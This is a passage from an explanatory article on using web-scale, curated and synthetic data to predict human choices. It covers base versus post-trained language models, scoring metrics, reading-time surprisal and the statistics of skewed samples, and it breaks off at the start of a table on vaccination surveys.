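# Web-scale, curated and synthetic data for predicting human preferences

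## What is being predicted, and from what data

Models of human preference are programs or formulas that estimate what people will choose, believe or like. Economists and psychologists have fitted such models to survey answers and laboratory choices for decades. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which learn by predicting text, as stand-ins for survey respondents and experimental subjects. AI developers also train related models to score a chatbot's answers the way a human rater would. The training data can be huge collections of internet text and votes, smaller, deliberately collected records of human behaviour, or artificial data. Researchers disagree about which kind works best, partly because they predict different things and score their predictions differently.

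Suppose someone can choose between $50 for certain and a coin toss that pays $120 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss is worth $60 on average, but plenty of people would take the $50. How could a model predict which people would take it?

### Where the data come from

Web-scale data are text, votes or clicks that developers gather from the internet in very large amounts, without a sampling plan. For the coin toss, these data include forum arguments about guaranteed money, personal finance advice, economics lecture notes, and possibly published experiments on the same kind of gamble. Few of the writers ever faced the gamble, and most of them are unidentified. A language model trained on these data learns to continue text, so a researcher can type in the question, end with "I choose the", and read off the probability the model gives each option.

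Developers curate web-scale data before training by removing duplicates, spam and low-quality pages, and they often add synthetic text. A web-trained model therefore reflects the developers' filters as well as how people write online.

Curated data are data that someone selected, cleaned or collected for a purpose. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a curated dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what appeared on the screen and which keys the person pressed. To predict people's choices about the coin toss, a researcher would train a model on sessions in which people faced similar gambles.

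Synthetic data come from a program, a theory or another model instead of from people. For example, one could take a formula for how people weigh gains, losses and odds, such as prospect theory, run it on a million invented gambles and train a model on the output. Experimenters rarely publish each participant's answers, so Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, created virtual respondents whose answers reproduce the published averages, spreads and treatment effects. They trained their model, Chiron, on these answers along with real questionnaires and personal writing. Mixtures like this are common, so it is safer to apply the labels "web-scale", "curated" and "synthetic" to datasets than to whole models.

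### A person, a population, an effect, a rater

The simplest target is one person's next choice. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) recorded which lottery 267 American adults chose from each of thirteen pairs, with real money at stake. They had a language model use each person's choices to predict what that person chose on thirteen similar pairs, and it was right 74% of the time.

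A retailer or a ministry usually cares less about named individuals than about the share of a population that would take the $50. An experimenter wants the effect of a change, such as how many people switch if the sure sum rises to $55 or the offer is worded differently. Wording can matter a lot. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* reproduces Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. About 72% preferred the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but about 78% preferred the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) rules out incomplete descriptions as the full explanation. The size of the effect is less settled. On a related problem, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* found that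 84% of people avoided risk for gains and 56% for losses, a much smaller gap, so a model can predict the direction of the shift correctly and still be badly wrong about how many people switch.

AI developers want to predict which of two AI-written responses a rater will prefer, and they train reward models to score responses for this purpose. A rater can prefer a response that doesn't resemble human writing. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked 100 annotators to judge 400 pairs of answers and say separately which answer looked human-written and which they preferred.

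Predicting one of these targets well does not guarantee predicting the others well. Suppose 70% of people take the $50 under one wording and 50% under another. A model that predicts 60% for both wordings misses each share by 10 points and predicts no effect of wording. A model that predicts 90% and 70% misses each share by 20 points but gets the 20-point effect exactly right, because its errors cancel.

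*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found the same split in real data from a climate-messaging experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with an average error 1.07 times as large, but their error on the effects of the messages was 2.10 times as large. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases. The models were small and are now old, so the error sizes are weak evidence about current systems, but the cancelling of errors is arithmetic and applies to any model.

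Predicting how a population answers is also different from predicting how one person answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving a language model one person's answers to over 500 questions, then compared each twin with its human on new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. The correlation between twins and humans, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people, was only 0.20. Most of the twins' accuracy therefore came from predicting how people in general answer. Binz and colleagues likewise found that adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt barely changed how well models predicted that participant.

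*Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that training a model to match the spread of human answers can lower its accuracy on single responses. In the coin-toss example, if 70% of people take the $50, a model that guesses "$50" for everyone is right 70% of the time. A model that guesses "$50" or "toss" at random in those same proportions matches the population's split, but it is right about individuals only 58% of the time.

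### What people say, do and would stand by

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the usual explanation for why the two differ, which is that people's statements lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers, while their behaviour is subject to constraints and trade-offs. A survey question about how a household would adjust its spending if its earnings rose by 10% collects stated preferences. A job applicant who chooses to work from home at $16.50 an hour over working in an office at $19 reveals a preference for working from home.

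What people say and what they do can differ widely. Among Li and Ji's human participants, belief in climate change and climate action correlated at just 0.11. In one model's simulated answers, the correlation ran from 0.39 to 0.75 depending on the prompt, overstating how closely actions follow beliefs. Web text probably encourages this error, since so much of it records what people say. Clicks and votes are closer to revealed preferences, though people give up almost nothing when they make those choices.

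The gap looks smaller for lotteries. Ellis and Huang also had participants write instructions for an AI agent. An agent working from these instructions predicted 71% of later choices, compared with 74% for the agent that saw past choices. The difference largely disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions, so much of it seems to come from the difficulty of putting a preference into words.

What people say they prefer and what they choose may both differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, define these reflective preferences as what a person would choose after full deliberation and without cognitive error. They showed students pairs of their own hypothetical retirement choices that broke basic rules of consistency, and let them reconsider. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%.

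Researchers still disagree about whether people are making a mistake when they break a rule of choice they have endorsed. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found that people who had done this changed their choices in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction unresolved in just over a third. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the deliberately absurd rules that the earlier study had included, and used lotteries where fear of regret gives a reason to break a rule. They classed about 70% of the clear-cut violations as intentional. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reran the original study and found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of its six rules. The answer seems to depend on the rule and on how the experimenter presents it. A model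 that predicted every choice perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes as well as their preferences, which is less of a problem for forecasting sales than for giving financial advice.

### Noise and skew

Noise is random error that differs from one observation to the next. Skew is systematic error that pushes an estimate in one direction and remains however much data one adds. Suppose again that 70% of all adults would take the $50. A random sample of 100 adults will usually give a figure between 61% and 79%, and a random sample of 10,000 will usually give one within one percentage point of 70%, because the noise in the estimate shrinks as the sample grows. If the data instead come from a forum of keen gamblers, where only 55% would take the $50, the estimate will be about 55% whether there are ten thousand replies or ten million.

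Random behaviour by individuals can skew the overall result. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested AI models on the job-choice experiment, in which an estimated 25–30% of applicants paid no attention and chose at random. If 30% of people did that with the coin toss, the share taking the $50 would drop from 70% to 64%, and a larger sample would not correct the drop.

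### Stages of training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Binz and colleagues found that base models predicted human responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset, such as transcripts of gambling experiments.

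Transfer is how well a model trained on one dataset predicts behaviour in another. It can fail even when the model fits the original data very well. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) fine-tuned fourteen models on 10.7 million recorded choices from 160 experiments. All fourteen beat the best model without that fine-tuning when tested on new participants in those experiments, but only three did so on eighteen experiments from outside the collection.

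### Keeping score

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between predicted and observed choice rates, so large misses count heavily. It can also be used to score forecasts of treatment effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of 862 treatment effects from study plans. The model's mean squared error was 0.021 squared standard deviations, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. Part of the model's error comes from noise in the trials themselves. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the remaining error was 0.015.

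Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the true values, regardless of scale. Predictions can therefore correlate strongly with real effects and still systematically overestimate their size, as they did in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026).

Negative log-likelihood scores a model on the probability it gave to what each person did. Lower is better, and the score rises sharply when the model was confident and wrong. A distance between distributions compares the whole spread of predicted answers with the human spread. Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is large when a model gives almost no probability to things people do, while Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along a scale to match the human ones.

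These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Here are three models of the coin toss, when 70% of people take the $50:

| Model's probability for the $50 | Chance that its answer matches a random person's | Squared error on the share | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 0.084 | 1.39 |
| 70% | 58% | 0 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.040 | 0.69 |

The model that nearly always picks the most common answer scores best on matching but worse on every other measure, even compared with an uninformed model. Saxena and colleagues encountered this problem with a test that counts a win whenever a model's answer is more typical of humans than a randomly drawn human's answer. Always answering "$50" would win 30% of the time, while a real person would win 21%. On this test, ordinary language models beat the leading "decision models", which return a probability for each option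 instead of writing text, in economic games. But the decision models were significantly closer to people on Wasserstein distance in 79 of 80 comparisons.

People answer the same question inconsistently, so no model can predict their answers perfectly. The best score possible given that inconsistency is called the noise ceiling. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters saw the same pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with one another on 71.4% of pairs and treats that figure as a practical upper bound. It concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, is close to that bound.

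The rate at which raters agree can understate how accurately a model could predict their choices. A rater who picks a favourite 80% of the time will repeat the same choice only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts the favourite would be right 80% of the time. If experts agree 71.4% of the time, the ceiling for predicting one expert's choice is between 71% and 83%. It is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in some pairs and higher if it is spread across all of them.

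An accuracy that sounds close to human also has to be compared with the score for random answers. An earlier test of the digital twins put their accuracy at 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers. In the later studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins scored 0.748 and random answers scored 0.629.

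## The case for web-scale text

People have described and argued about their choices online for more than thirty years. A forum thread about whether to accept a settlement or go to court involves the same kind of choice as the coin toss, but with details an experimenter would rarely include, such as overdue rent or a cousin who held out for more and lost. The case for web-scale text is that a model trained to predict enough of these threads will learn how people choose, even though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

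### How predicting text could teach a model about people

A base model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. It gives a probability to every possible token, and the lower the probability it gave the token that follows, the larger the penalty. The penalty is the same negative log-likelihood used to score the three models of the coin toss.

Suppose that half the people who write about the $50 offer mention overdue rent, and 90% of them take the money. The other half mention poker, and 50% of them take it. A model that predicts 70% for everyone gets an average penalty of 0.61, while one that uses these details gets 0.51. A model can therefore lower its penalty by inferring what kind of person is writing and what such people tend to say, without anyone having to label the writers.

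Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this idea into an equation. If c is the conversation so far, u is what the person says next, and z is everything unrecorded about the speaker, such as beliefs, mood and goals, then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The prediction is an average of what each kind of speaker who might have produced the conversation so far would say next, with more weight on the more likely speakers. If the text gives no clue about the writer, the coin-toss model weights the two groups equally and predicts 70%. A mention of last night's poker game shifts weight to the players, which moves the prediction towards 50%.

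Training pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. These match the frequencies among people only under a big assumption, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge, that "the corpus itself is representative".

Individual posts are unreliable because people mistype, joke, exaggerate and misremember. If these errors are as likely to push an estimate up as down, they mostly cancel out over millions of posts. They cancel out less well for either-or choices, where random mistakes pull the measured share for each option towards 50%, as they did with the inattentive job applicants.

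The biggest attraction of web text is its coverage. Experimenters have tested people in fairly few situations, often ones that can be shown on a computer screen. A government that wants to know how people will respond to a new kind of pension may have no past experiment to fit a formula to. But many people online worry about pensions, distrust governments and put off paperwork, and a model that has learned these patterns separately might be able to combine them to predict the response. The claim about coverage is also the hardest part of the argument to test, because the most useful predictions concern situations where nobody has yet recorded what people do.

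### Base models and the assistants made from them

If web text teaches a model how people behave, a base model should need no special training to predict what participants in experiments will do. Turning it into an assistant could easily make its predictions worse, since developers want an assistant to have one consistent voice.

Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201, their collection of experiment transcripts. They gave a model each transcript up to just before the participant's response, then recorded the probability it assigned to that response. They did this for base models from three families (Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3) and for their post-trained versions.

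Post-training made the predictions worse by an average Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models (ordinary chat assistants), 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models, which also handle images. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, so the decline was consistent but small.

Binz and colleagues found that assistants predicted individual choices correctly less often than base models did. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because it worsens a model's score without changing which choice the model rates most likely. Post-training must therefore also change which choices the model predicts.

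Predictive accuracy fell most in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts, which a base model learns from text and reasoning training replaces with correct answers. Users presumably want correct answers, but these are less useful for predicting what people will do. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people better even on unfamiliar tasks, so post-training does not always reduce accuracy.

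The gap has grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept improving over the same generations, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

If a base model works out who is writing, personal details such as age and nationality should improve its predictions. In Psych-201, they changed the predictions by only −0.02 to 0.02, and they did not help even in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. But Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits leaves almost everything about a person unspecified. The transcripts also contained the participant's earlier choices, which probably predict the next choice much better than age does.

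Conversations show a similar pattern. Kang and colleagues measured how well seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions predicted their own replies and those of real people. The base models predicted both about equally well, while the instruction-tuned versions predicted their own replies very well and human ones much less well. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that instruction tuning typically raises a model's perplexity on Reddit conversations by 50% to 100%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so a perplexity of ten would rise to between fifteen and twenty. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) compared models with 126 English speakers who judged alternative word orders, and most of the models that agreed best with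 people were base versions.

However, base models sometimes wander off topic, and in long conversations they can lose track of what the simulated person wanted. Kang and colleagues got their best results by having a base model write several replies and an assistant choose one without changing its wording.

### Where assistants predict better

The base model's advantage seems to depend on the situation. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and the assistants the same organisations made from them predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games.

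In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends a product of uncertain quality and the buyer decides whether to trust the recommendation. In the negotiation game, the players haggle over a price. The repeated matrix games last ten rounds. Each is either the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, or a game where the players want to coordinate but disagree about how.

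For each human decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the history of the game up to that point. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to answers such as "accept" and "reject", then measured how well these correlated with what people did. They compared models in pairs, and dropped a comparison if either model often put its probability on something other than the allowed answers, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. That left 235 comparisons in the repeated games. They also tested the models on games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

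| Setting | Base model predicted better | Assistant predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Prompt format does not explain the base models' lead in repeated games. They still won by about five to one when both models received plain text, and also when both received the assistant's chat format. The lead was larger among bigger models. The 235 comparisons are far from independent, since 97 involve Qwen models, many of them closely related. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported p-values suggest, but base models also won most comparisons in each of the other large model families.

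Assistants won by 4.1 to 1 in the one-shot games and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. The same reversal appeared within the repeated games. In bargaining, assistants led 61 to 32 in the opening round, but base models led 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing normative theories of how people should act from descriptive theories of how they do act. Developers train assistants to give answers that human raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of cooperation, fairness and good sense. Many people act roughly sensibly in a simple, one-off decision, but over several rounds they bluff, bear grudges and retaliate, so an assistant that predicts good behaviour will be wrong more often.

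The mathematics of post-training shows how this could happen. In the usual method, the ideal result of training is

new p(x) ∝ old p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where x is an answer, r(x) is its reward and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose a base model expects 60% of players to forgive a betrayal and 40% to retaliate. If the rewards make r/β higher by 1 for forgiving, the model's 60% becomes 80%. If they make it higher by 2, it becomes 92%. Where almost everyone forgives, this improves the prediction. Where 60% forgive, it ruins a prediction that was already right.

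The one-shot games offer some direct support. Shapira and colleagues computed each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, so theory works fairly well in this setting. The assistants' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Post-training had therefore moved the predictions towards theory.

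Another possible reading is that assistants are better at understanding a set of rules, while base models are better at continuing an established pattern. That would also produce a reversal after the first round, and Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage. The histories are slightly unusual too, because the human players' opponents were language models.

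The lottery result appears to conflict with Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse in every kind of experiment they examined, including risky choice. The results may differ because the models had different information. A Psych-201 transcript shows the participant's choices so far, much like the later rounds of a bargaining game, whereas the lottery test gave the models no history. The lottery test was also scored by correlation, which, unlike negative log-likelihood, doesn't measure whether the predicted percentages are right. If these differences are the reason, an assistant might be better for ranking new gambles by popularity, and a base model for predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones.

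### Does more web text improve the predictions?

Both studies compare a base model with an assistant made from it. The two models share the same pretraining text, so the comparison shows what post-training damages, but not what additional web text contributes or whether another kind of text would have done better.

The improvement in Qwen base models from one generation to the next is only weak evidence that web-scale text helps. Newer models have usually trained on more text, but the developers also changed how they filtered it and how much synthetic material they added. Model size also complicates comparisons between generations, because the best predictor overall, Qwen2.5-72B, is an older model, and Alibaba has not released base models that large in later generations.

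A cleaner experiment would keep the architecture, size and training method constant, change only the text, and then test the models on human choices. Training such models is feasible. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general method for retraining models on altered pretraining data to see how their behaviour changes. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained small models on two collections cut to the same total number of words, one with documents averaging over 1,000 words and the other fewer than nine. But nobody seems to have tested models like these on human choices.

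*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of text. It tests 85 base models trained with between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. The models share one architecture and one collection of filtered web text, called DCLM, so changes in filtering, synthetic content or architecture can't explain differences in their results. But more computation meant a larger model, more text or both, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of text from that of model size.

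The models' predictions improved steadily with more computation. On Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201, computation explained 97% of the variation in the models' loss, which is their negative log-likelihood on human choices. It explained 85% for opinions in the World Values Survey, and 88% in a third test, where the models predicted how Americans in a long-running study would answer in 2019, given their answers since 1986. None of the 85 models was trained specifically for these tasks. Ordinary web text evidently contains a good deal of information about human choices, and models extract more of it as they grow.

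A lower loss did not always bring more correct guesses. In about a third of the behavioural tasks, the loss either was only weakly linked to the number of correct guesses or did not fall at all. These tasks included a well-known set of risky choices, and Ziems and colleagues conclude that scale does not help models capture risk aversion. This result may partly reflect the use of correct guesses as the measure, since a model can improve its predicted probabilities without changing its best guess. However, larger models were no better than smaller ones on this task even after fine-tuning, which suggests that the measure does not fully explain the result.

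Ziems and colleagues also estimated how much more computation it would take to fix the remaining errors. In one repeated-choice task, raising accuracy from 72% to 90% would take about 40 times as much computation, if people are consistent enough for any model to reach 90%. In the long-running American study, a gain of five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much. For opinions in Myanmar, which web text covers thinly, they calculated that 83 times as much could bring the error close to zero.

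The Myanmar figure looks too optimistic. It assumes that every tenfold increase in computation removes the same amount of error, but in the paper's scaling equation it removes the same proportion. With the same slope, 83 times the computation would reduce the error from 0.48 to about 0.16, and no amount of computation would bring it to zero.

### Reading times

Training language models on more text has made them worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. People read more slowly when a word surprises them, and researchers use a language model to measure that surprise. A word's surprisal is −log p(word | preceding text), so it is high when the model gave the word a low probability. To test a model, researchers predict reading times from simple facts such as word length, then add surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves.

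*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) used eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and the developers saved copies of each model during training. Comparing copies of one model therefore isolates the effect of training on more text. The human data came from 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials.

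For most of the models, surprisal predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens and less well after that. Model size made no systematic difference at two billion tokens, but after all 300 billion, every increase in size made the fit worse.

Oh and Schuler think the models became too good at predicting text. Someone reading a novel will pause over an unusual noun that a model trained on a large part of the internet may predict easily. They note that the peak might shift if the analysis accounted for how common each word is. Also, a copy saved early in a long training run isn't quite the same as a model whose developers planned to stop there. Neither point explains why the fit kept getting worse for so long.

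One suspicion was that the models had memorised the test passages, many of which are available online. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested this with three new models, trained on about 21 billion tokens of text that shared no run of more than eleven tokens with the passages. The larger models still fitted reading times worse in all five datasets. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same pattern in brain scans.

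Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. A reader's eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, before the brain has had time to take the whole context into account. Reading speed should therefore depend mostly on how common a word is and how often it follows the word or two before it. These are n-gram statistics, which come from counting short sequences of words. Across three families of models and two sets of eye-tracking data, the models whose probabilities most resembled n-gram statistics also tended to predict reading times best. For the Pythia models, both the resemblance and the fit to human reading times peak at around two billion tokens of training.

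Michaelov and Levy also calculated n-gram statistics from six text collections using the same method, so only the text varied. The research on choices lacks this comparison. Statistics from C4, a cleaned-up sample of the whole web, matched human readers better than its size would predict. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the other collections are less like everyday language because their makers selected for quality, for example by adding books and scientific articles or by keeping only pages that people had shared on Reddit. If the same is true of choices, filtering text to build a better assistant could make a model worse at predicting people. This is still a guess, because the collections differ in several ways at once.

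Large models may still contain the information that predicts how people read. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from the models' internal layers, as if the model had stopped partway through. For people reading newspaper editorials, surprisal from layers 20% to 40% of the way through improved the prediction by 17.8 points of log-likelihood, compared with 10.4 for surprisal from the final fifth. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that the analysis picks the best layer separately for each dataset and measures the fit on the same data, which biases the comparison in favor of the internal layers.

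Kuribayashi and colleagues found the opposite in a slower task called the "maze", in which people build a sentence by choosing which of two words can come next. Surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the prediction by only 1.6 points, while surprisal from the final fifth improved it by 31.8. The maze is more like choosing between $50 and a coin toss than ordinary reading is, because people have to make a decision.

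The decline isn't universal even for ordinary reading. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of web text and tested 40 saved copies of each. Larger models predicted total reading time better for a detective novel, where the improvement from surprisal was 1,216 points with the smallest model and 2,642 with the largest. For encyclopaedia-style passages, the improvement fell from 100 points with the smallest model to 28 with the largest. For news reports, most of the models predicted best within the first 2.5 billion tokens of training and then got worse.

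These results also count against n-gram statistics as the full explanation. The largest model moved away from these statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news. The type of text might matter, but it is hard to tell from only one novel and twelve encyclopaedia passages.

Predictions of people's choices do not seem to worsen with more training text, as Pythia's fit to reading times did. By a standard rule of thumb, the models that Ziems and colleagues tested were trained on from roughly one billion tokens to between fifteen and twenty billion. Their predictions kept improving across that range, which includes the point where Pythia's fit began to fall. Current models train on trillions of tokens. At that scale, the main evidence that more text still helps is the improvement in Qwen's base models,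 which changed in several other ways at the same time.

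## Why more data does not remove skew

If people who write online choose differently from people in general, a model trained on their text will reproduce the difference even after a trillion tokens. Survey statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades and can calculate how useful a skewed dataset is.

### The arithmetic of a skewed sample

Suppose a researcher estimates the share of adults who would take the $50 by averaging n answers. The expected squared error of the estimate is

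squared error = skew² + σ²/n

where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. For a question with two answers, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when people split evenly and 0.46 when they split 70–30. Collecting more answers shrinks σ²/n and does nothing to the skew.

A skew of 5 points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error. With σ at 0.5, a random sample with no skew has a squared error of 0.25/n, or 0.0025 when n is 100. A random sample of more than 100 people therefore has a lower squared error than any number of answers with that skew. In general, a random sample needs σ²/skew² people to match the error from skew alone. That is 2,500 people if the skew is one point, and about nine for the forum of keen gamblers, where 55% rather than 70% would take the $50.

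The usual margin of error makes things worse, because researchers calculate it from σ/√n and leave out the skew. Here is what happens with a skew of 5 points, when the researcher reports an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate:

| Number of answers | Typical error, skewed data | Typical error, random sample | Chance that the skewed data's interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
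| 100 | 7.1 points | 5.0 points | 84% |
| 400 | 5.6 points | 2.5 points | 50% |
| 2,500 | 5.1 points | 1.0 point | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 points | 0.05 points | 0% |

More data narrows the confidence interval around a skewed estimate without removing the skew. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A small skewed sample at least has a wide interval, which gives the reader some warning.

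Skewed data can still be better than a tiny random sample. Forty random answers have a typical error of 7.9 points, so a thousand answers with a 5-point skew are a better choice for anyone who can't collect more than forty random ones.

### How noise turns into skew

Random errors don't cancel in the answers to a yes/no question, because a "yes" can only be misrecorded as a "no". If a fraction e of the answers flip at random, then

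recorded share = (1 − e) × true share + e × (1 − true share)

Suppose 80% of people would answer yes to a question, but a quarter of all answers are flipped, whether yes or no. Three quarters of the 80% stay as yes, which gives 60%, and a quarter of the other 20% become yes, which adds 5%. The recorded share is therefore 65%, and collecting a million more answers would not move it toward 80%.

This noise pulls every share halfway towards 50%. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would say yes, the data will show 65% and 55%. The groups stay in the right order, but the gap between them halves. A model trained on these answers to minimise its negative log-likelihood will learn to predict 65% and 55%. It will still predict the most common answer correctly, so a test that counts correct predictions can miss the problem.

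A researcher who knows the error rate e can reverse the calculation and recover the 80%, since (0.65 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. But this doubles the sampling error, and it depends on knowing e. If the researcher assumed that 20% of the answers had flipped, the result would be 75%. People who choose at random, as the inattentive job applicants did, still pick the option they prefer half the time, so 30% of people choosing at random distorts the result as much as flipping 15% of the answers.

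### Meng's identity

To study how much skew to expect in data collected without a sampling design, Meng rewrote the error of an average in terms of who ends up in the data.

Take a population of N people. Let G be each person's answer, with 1 for the $50 and 0 for the coin toss. Let R be 1 if the dataset includes that person and 0 if it doesn't. The dataset covers n people, or a fraction f = n/N of the population. The average answer in the data is mean(R × G)/mean(R), and subtracting the population average gives

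error = [mean(R × G) − mean(R) × mean(G)] / mean(R)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, and mean(R) is f. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these in gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the "data defect correlation", the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and giving a particular answer.

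In a hypothetical village of ten people, five would take the $50. Four people reply to a survey, and three of them would take it, so the survey estimate is 75%. The true share is 50%, so the error is 0.25. The identity gives the same error, because the product of ρ (0.41), √(6/4) (1.22) and σ (0.5) is 0.25. The identity is algebraic, so it holds whenever the recorded answers are true.

In a random sample, the size of ρ is typically about 1/√N. That cancels the √N in the middle term, which is why a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. For a given ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size then grows in proportion to √N, which Meng calls the "Law of Large Populations".

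The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. In a large population it is approximately

effective sample size = n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²

If ρ is 0.05 and the data cover half the population, the effective sample size is 400. This holds for both 500,000 answers from a city of a million and 115 million answers from the Americans eligible to vote in 2016.

Meng estimated the correlation ρ at about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large online survey before the 2016 election. If all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, this correlation would have made them only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Even a small difference in response rates can produce it. In an evenly divided electorate, ρ would be about −0.005 if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else responded.

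By this identity, the small survey isn't always more accurate. Meng compares a 1% random sample, of whom 60% respond, with administrative records that cover 80% of a population. The records give the more accurate estimate unless their ρ is more than 26 times as large as the survey's. If they cover only half the population, the threshold drops to 13 times. Covering a large share of the population helps, but few collections of votes or posts come close to doing so.

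### Three surveys of the same vaccinations

Nobody can estimate ρ from the data alone, because everyone in the data has R = 1. Estimating it also requires an outside record of the truth, such as the count of first COVID-19 vaccine doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. All three overestimated how many American adults had received a first dose.

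| Survey | Responses | How it recruited people | What it weighted on | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
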